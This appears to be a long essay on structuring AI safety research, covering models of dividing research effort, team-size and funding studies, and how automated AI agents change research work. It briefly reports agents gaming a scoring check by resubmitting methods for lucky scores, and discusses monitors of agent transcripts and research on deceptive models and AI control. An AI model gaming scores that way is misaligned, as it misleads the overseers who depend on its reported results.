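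Kitcher's main example is a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods. If n people use a method, it succeeds with probability

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that the group finds the answer is the sum of the two methods' chances of success.

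Take twenty researchers, with p at 60 per cent for method A, 30 per cent for method B, and k at 0.2:

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 77.8% |

Everyone agrees that A is twice as promising as B, yet the group does best with eight people on B. Those eight would add about 4 percentage points if they joined the others on A, but they add 24 on B. For N researchers, the best number on A is (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k, which is 11.7 here. A group of three or four does best with everyone on A.

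Ambition can bring researchers close to this split without anyone directing them. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everybody who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will then prefer B because it is less crowded. With these numbers, fifteen researchers settle on A and five on B, which gives the group a 76 per cent chance of finding the structure.

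The result changes for methods that need a critical mass, which Kitcher describes as progressing slowly at first, speeding up once enough people join, and then levelling off. If each method needs twelve people to reach full potential and the field has only ten, putting all ten on A gives a 56 per cent chance of success, while putting five on each gives 34 per cent. Even a field with plenty of people can get stuck on A, because one person who leaves cannot make B viable. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move several people at once. This is a good argument for having organisations, though not very small ones.

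One large organisation can follow several approaches. A director with twenty staff could assign twelve to A and eight to B. Splitting the staff between two employers helps only if the director would otherwise put them all on one approach. That is a real risk in AI safety, where many organisations form around one researcher's idea.

*Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an argument by the philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg that the model behaves quite differently when two key assumptions are slightly weakened. They conclude that it can't establish that competition for credit leads to the best split, and prefer to picture research as exploring an unknown landscape. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reply in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately looking for novel approaches isn't necessarily the best way to explore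 it.

Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct answer, but alignment researchers might pursue two methods for years and still disagree about whether either had worked. This is the bigger difficulty for AI safety, because trying a variety of methods is worth less when the field can't tell which ones succeeded.

### Whether researchers should share less

Separate groups might also protect a good idea from early bad luck. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on the treatment they find more promising, so only the last two test the new one.

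Both researchers who test the new treatment happen to get results that count slightly against it. Once all four researchers have seen these results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. Nobody now thinks the treatment is worth testing, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been 56 per cent and she would have run another test.

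Zollman then simulated groups that shared results in different ways. Groups in which each researcher saw the results of only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results, but they took much longer.

The advantage turns out to be fragile. In Zollman's simulations the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated them with other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the benefit of sharing less fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank in larger groups, even with Zollman's tiny difference between treatments:

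| 100 researchers | Reach the right answer | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all results | 99.12% | 20 |
| Each sees two neighbours' results | 100% | 1,977 |

People who expect transformative AI within a decade could hardly accept an almost hundredfold delay for less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

AI safety resembles the cases in which sharing less helps. The field is small, its agendas are hard to rank, and most experiments provide little evidence about which agenda is best. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a later review, Zollman (2025) agrees that diversity matters mainly for hard problems. He also cites laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members saw less of one another's work.

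But there are better ways to keep an unpopular option alive. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having researchers keep testing it even when it looks worse, or requiring more data to settle a question. Either would let everyone use all the available results. A funder could apply the first idea by promising a team three years of funding for an unfashionable agenda, whatever the first experiments show. Stubbornness helps only up to a point, though. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a group may never agree if its members start with extreme beliefs and also see little of one another's evidence.

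Founding more organisations would barely reduce how much safety researchers share their work. They read the same forums, and people at two small organisations in a shared office may know more about each other's work than people in two departments of a large company.

### Small teams and new ideas

The best-known evidence for small groups comes from a 2019 study by Wu, Wang and Evans, covering 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), they found that teams of three or fewer more often introduced ideas that disrupted a subject, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Wu, Wang and Evans recommended supporting teams of many sizes, because large teams often develop small teams' discoveries.

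The finding relies on the disruption index, the citation measure that Chu and Evans also used. For any paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its sources. The index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Suppose a is 6, b is 4 and c is 10, so the paper scores 0.1. If it had cited more sources, some later papers would have moved from a to b, and c would have grown. With a at 4, b at 6 and c at 30, the score would be −0.05 for the same discovery.

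This matters because large teams cite more sources. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. The relationship reversed, and larger teams scored as more disruptive. It also reversed under a new measure that compares a paper with one of its sources at a time and averages the results. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) found almost no relationship after similar corrections. Going from two authors to twenty-five raised the score by 0.09 standard deviations.

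Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, soon replied with two colleagues (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* discusses a Nobel Prize-winning paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter, from sodium. Another team had just done this with rubidium, so the paper built on an earlier breakthrough. The original index gives it −0.55, which fits that history, while the new measure gives it +0.61. The new measure averages over many obscure sources, and a paper nearly always looks disruptive when compared with a source that few people cite. Of 107 prize-winning papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work, the new measure classes 106 as disruptive.

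This is a strong objection to the new measure, but it doesn't support the whole 2019 finding. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists, they showed that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas. They did not show that small teams were more likely to produce disruptive work, which is the part of the finding that people need to argue for small organisations.

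The number of authors on a paper doesn't show the size of the organisation behind it. Google DeepMind can publish a paper by three people, and three tiny organisations can together write one with fifteen authors. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether researchers should work in small or large organisations.

### Spreading money and opening fields

Research on grants is a little closer to a funder's problem. In 2020, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed 92 papers on whether to concentrate research money on a few scientists or spread it widely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading it. Many of the empirical studies found that output rose no faster than the size of the grant, and often more slowly.

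This suggests that AI safety donors should hesitate before giving one research group a very large sum when several others could use the money. It supports founding new organisations less strongly, because a university scientist who gets a small grant already has an employer with a payroll and a building, while a new organisation has to pay for both.

Large groups can also discourage people with other ideas. In 2019 Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to fields in the life sciences when a leading scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader while the leader was alive.

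If AI safety works the same way, an organisation founded by outsiders may add more than one founded by a famous researcher's former students. But biology has many trained outsiders with their own laboratories, ready to enter when a field opens. In AI safety, MIRI's retreat from its main research programme may instead have put people off similar work. A small field may need its leaders to show that a subject is worth studying.

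### Whether the organisations are really different

Organisations add variety only if they make different choices or different mistakes. Suppose several organisations judge whether a safety method works, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho). Averaging n such judgements is then as informative as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten organisations are worth 1.8 independent judgements and twenty are worth 1.9. Doubling their number achieves almost nothing. Reducing ρ to 0.2 among the original ten would raise the figure to 3.6.

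Shared methods and training probably raise ρ. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that as scientists come to share data, methods and collaborators, they feel surer of their results while genuine replication becomes less likely. Agreement among ten safety organisations whose staff attended the same fellowship is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent organisations.

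Funders can copy one another too. Zollman illustrates the danger with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people announce red, and you are fourth and draw two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your marbles and theirs together are either evenly split or mostly red. You announce red as well. Everyone after you may do the same, even if most of them draw more blue than red. In laboratory tests, groups have mostly behaved as this theory predicts.

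If three funders support an organisation because a respected funder already has, the four grants reflect little more than one independent judgement of the organisation. The three would add more if they decided before hearing what the first had done.

Coefficient Giving provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and a small number of fellowships train many of the staff. Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that a few funders and recruitment routes have made AI safety policy organisations very alike. Most do some research, publicise it and talk to policymakers, and they rarely disagree in public, so outsiders treat them as one movement. When some of them campaigned for SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate advanced AI models, the campaign backfired and most of the others suffered politically too.

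Leicht says the cause is not a lack of organisations. He would like some to specialise in a single policy area or become openly partisan. A narrower agenda might also bring in different funders, since a group that works only on labour policy could apply to donors who would never support "AI safety". His essay is one observer's opinion and concerns policy work, where looking alike has a political disadvantage that it may not have in technical research.

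The evidence on technical organisations is more mixed. The Shallow Review lists many agendas and Catalyze's pilot included a range of organisations, which suggests variety. But most safety papers at conferences, many of them by outsiders, fall under three topics. Two organisations can also study different topics while sharing an assumption that turns out to be wrong, such as that methods tested on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

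A funder could check how varied the independent technical organisations are by recording each one's agenda, its largest donor and the programmes its leaders attended. If most pairs had two of the three in common, another organisation would probably add less variety than its separate name suggests.

### Work that AI companies leave to others

Whatever they have in common, independent organisations at least don't answer to an AI company's managers. This affects which subjects they can study. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Some of the results were:

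| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs of how a system will behave | 2 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous, in order to study them) | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| AI control | 0 |

The most popular topic is also commercially useful, because training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's products, protect its reputation or help it comply with regulation. They concluded that companies had little reason to do much more work on safety by design, model organisms or interactions between AI systems. An outside organisation working on one of these subjects would be less likely to duplicate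 a company's work.

AI control is an example of what outsiders can contribute. None of the 80 papers was about it, but Redwood Research had published its first paper on the subject before the count ended.

The count is more than two years old and misses research that companies kept private. Delaney and colleagues also chose not to consider how promising each subject was, and companies may have good reasons to neglect some of them.

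Even an independent team may need a company's permission to examine its newest model, and a company that dislikes the results can be less helpful next time. A large institute with its own money might cope with this better than a five-person group. The need for research outside the companies is therefore a reason to have some independent organisations, but not necessarily many small ones.

### What the extra administration costs

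Suppose every organisation, whatever its size, loses the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to administration and fundraising. Of the 100 researchers, the equivalent of 92.5 would be left for research if they were split among five organisations, and 70 if they were split among twenty. This calculation favours large organisations because it leaves out the time they also spend on coordination.

The benefit depends on how many agendas these people pursue. If λ, the exponent for diminishing returns, is 0.5 and all agendas are equally good, output is proportional to the square root of the number of agendas times the number of researchers. Setting the first arrangement at 100 gives:

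| Arrangement | People left for research | Agendas | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five organisations | 92.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Twenty organisations | 70 | 5 | 87 |
| Twenty organisations | 70 | 7 | 103 |
| Twenty organisations | 70 | 20 | 174 |
| One organisation | 98.5 | 20 | 206 |

If the twenty small organisations pursue the same five agendas as the large ones, the field loses 13 per cent of its output. They need at least seven different agendas to do better than the large ones. In practice they would need more, because the sixth and seventh agendas are probably worse than the first five, and some agendas need more people than a small organisation has.

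A single organisation with twenty agendas would be the best arrangement only if its director paid people for years to follow ideas that he or she thought were wrong, and to publish results that embarrassed the organisation. Few directors would do this reliably. How much is worth spending on the administration of separate organisations depends largely on how many good agendas a large employer would refuse to support.

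## How automated research changes the value of staff and of direction

So far, the comparisons of staff, agendas and organisations have assumed that people do the research. At AI companies, agents now do much of it. These are AI systems that can write code, run experiments and act on the results with little supervision. Their spread suggests a new argument for putting agendas first:

1. Agents can carry out experiments cheaply, so execution stops being scarce.
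2. People still have to choose the problems and check the results, so those tasks become the scarce ones.
3. A better agenda therefore gains value relative to more staff.

The second step resembles Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If execution takes up a share f of a project's time and agents make it s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If execution takes 80 per cent of a project's time and agents do it ten times as fast, the project runs 3.6 times as fast, and the share of time spent on choosing and checking rises from 20 to 71 per cent. Doubling the agents' speed again would raise the overall speedup only to 4.2 times, while halving the time spent on choosing and checking would raise it to 5.6.

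*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to explain why AI companies keep delegating more steps. It cites Anthropic's statement that about 80 per cent of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for human input.

### Problems that come with a score

Agents are already good at research when a test can score their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five agents to fix ten known faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used its scores to plan the next attempt. They continued for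 up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

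Chen and colleagues warn against directly comparing the agents' result with the human researchers', because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If every method were equally good and scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four human ideas would score about 1 above it. The study is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply than that they have better ideas. Five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, at $4 an hour each in model fees and excluding the cost of chips, while one researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

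In another of their experiments, thirty runs started from a human idea and thirty let the agents choose their own approach. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents could do without advice on method, at least after reading what other researchers had published. This is weak evidence against agendas, because people had already chosen the faults and the tests in both groups, and those choices make up most of an agenda.

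### Questions that do not

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions with no score to improve. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was prepared for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

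The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the colleagues who had made predictions. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. On the personas question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the experiments, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning them. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money for execution did not hold them back.

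Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But most of the same failures appeared when they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen's successful agents ran on the same model as these unsuccessful ones, Claude Opus 4.8, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference.

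### Whether choosing will stay scarce

Newer models have improved at part of what those agents did badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight fixed problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months.

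If that continues, the ability to design experiments for a given problem will soon be abundant. That ability is part of research taste, so the second step of the argument should be narrowed to the claim that skill at choosing problems may stay scarce even if skill at designing experiments does not. TasteVal does not measure how well models choose problems. It also gives models quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

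Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in 540 of the models' submissions. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let agents choose their own research questions. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small experiments in sets of five, and ranked each set. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, whatever their rank. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also extended the original paper in a non-obvious way. Only about 5 per cent of the experiments opened a new direction. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the most valuable in its set more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the first experiment the agent wrote.

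Only about five per cent of the agents' proposals were new directions, but human researchers, who were not given the same papers, might do no better. That rate may also be enough. A single agent's set of five proposals cost about $15, so a hundred proposals would cost around $300 and include about five new directions. Somebody would then have to recognise those five, and the agents' rankings did not clearly help with that.

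Agents also tend to propose the same ideas. On one of Kanke's papers, all eight sets of experiments from the four larger models began with the same one. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy were of one type. A thousand agents can therefore add much less variety than a thousand researchers, and two organisations that use the same model may overlook the same things.

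People still choose the direction of most research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that when agents help create benchmarks, people play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. Coming up with ideas is also the task Chen and colleagues left to people. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Pistillo and colleagues consider decision-making the part of AI research that companies have delegated least, but they see early signs of change. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. Jack Clark of Anthropic predicts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, more likely than not, an AI system will be able to make a better version of itself when told to by the end of 2028. Clark works for a company that sells AI systems, and a model that can improve its successor's abilities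 might still be poor at deciding which safety problems matter. But someone who believes his prediction has little reason to fund a five-year programme to train people to set research agendas.

### Why checking is hard

If AI systems start proposing research agendas, people will have to judge those agendas. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect human researchers at that stage to resemble a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. The whole field would then depend on a skill that its grantmakers already find difficult.

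Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are most concerned about research tasks that have no clear test of success and where human judgement is often wrong. One is deciding what an experiment on a harmless model shows about a dangerous one. Another is combining many results that rest on the same assumptions and may all be wrong together.

Training agents on human approval can make this worse, because the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. In many sciences, later work would expose these mistakes, but a company that wrongly believes its model is safe may deploy it before that happens. Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can catch mistakes that the existing reviewers miss.

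People already read very little of what agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors are meant to detect harmful behaviour, not weak research, but a safety organisation with hundreds of agents would face a similar problem. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but they cannot know how many other cases their monitor missed.

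AI reviewers may take over some of the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, they raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether the agents' own reviewer, which rejected every draft, would have recognised a good one.

For now, agents are most useful for agendas whose results are easy to score. This could strengthen the drift that Wentworth complains about. If agents cut the effort of measurable work by a factor of ten but don't do the same for the hard central problems of alignment, researchers who want results will have even more reason to choose measurable work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark.

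### Connectors and juniors

Employers expect automation to change whom they hire. In interviews MATS Research held in late 2025, most of the technical organisations predicted that Connectors, who open new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years as AI took over the daily work of running experiments. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years.

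This forecast comes from employers, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. The author told a reader his impression was that such predictions had been right about the direction of change but were "subject to change". He added that AI companies still want Iterators, but increasingly ones with exceptional research taste. The employers made their forecast around the time progress on TasteVal sped up, so they may have underestimated how soon AI would design experiments well. That would leave Connectors with a narrower advantage.

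Juniors have a more immediate problem, because many Iterators develop research taste by running experiments, and agents now do that work. MATS Research reports that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers who hand every question to an AI may lose their sense of which questions are difficult and which are worth answering. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that this makes the few far-reaching questions harder to identify.

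The loss could slow the whole field's growth. In the earlier model of supervision, if automation left one junior per supervisor instead of three, and 5 per cent of juniors became supervisors each year instead of 10 per cent, growth would fall from 30 per cent a year to 5 per cent.

Agents could also help juniors learn, although nobody seems to have tested this. A junior who once spent a month coding one experiment could now see the results of twenty in that time, and would get more practice at judging what is worth trying. Learning from those results would probably require a supervisor who made the junior predict each one beforehand and explain the mistakes. Giving juniors agents and asking for more papers would probably not have the same effect.

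### Who directs, checks and pays

Automation makes staff who only run experiments less valuable, but not staff who can direct and check agents. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and agents that do the work of another 900. If the budget for agents is fixed, one more person who only runs experiments raises capacity by 0.1 per cent. But if that person can direct and check agents that do the work of nine more people, and there is money to run them, capacity rises by 1 per cent, because the newcomer adds as much work as ten researchers did before automation. The third step of the argument therefore holds only for staff who carry out experiments.

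These people still need employers, or at least somebody to pay them, secure their computers and take responsibility for their results, but the organisations could be smaller. A Connector who once needed eight Iterators to pursue an idea might manage with two colleagues and a large computing budget. Organisations with unusual agendas would then be easier to start, but harder to justify as a way of creating jobs.

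The computing budget could become the main obstacle. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 by November. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who spend more than $7,000 a day on agents, over ten times what a typical researcher spends. One such person would use up Hobbhahn's larger starter package, $500,000 for five people for six months, in 71 days. Chen and colleagues' experiments show that much useful work costs far less. Better-designed experiments can also make up for some missing computing power, but probably not for a hundredfold difference.

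Some models are also not available at any price. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the public version's abilities in advanced AI research. Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, could use Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65 per cent on their safety audit, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after full training. An outside organisation with the same idea and the staff to carry it out would still have needed Anthropic's permission to try.
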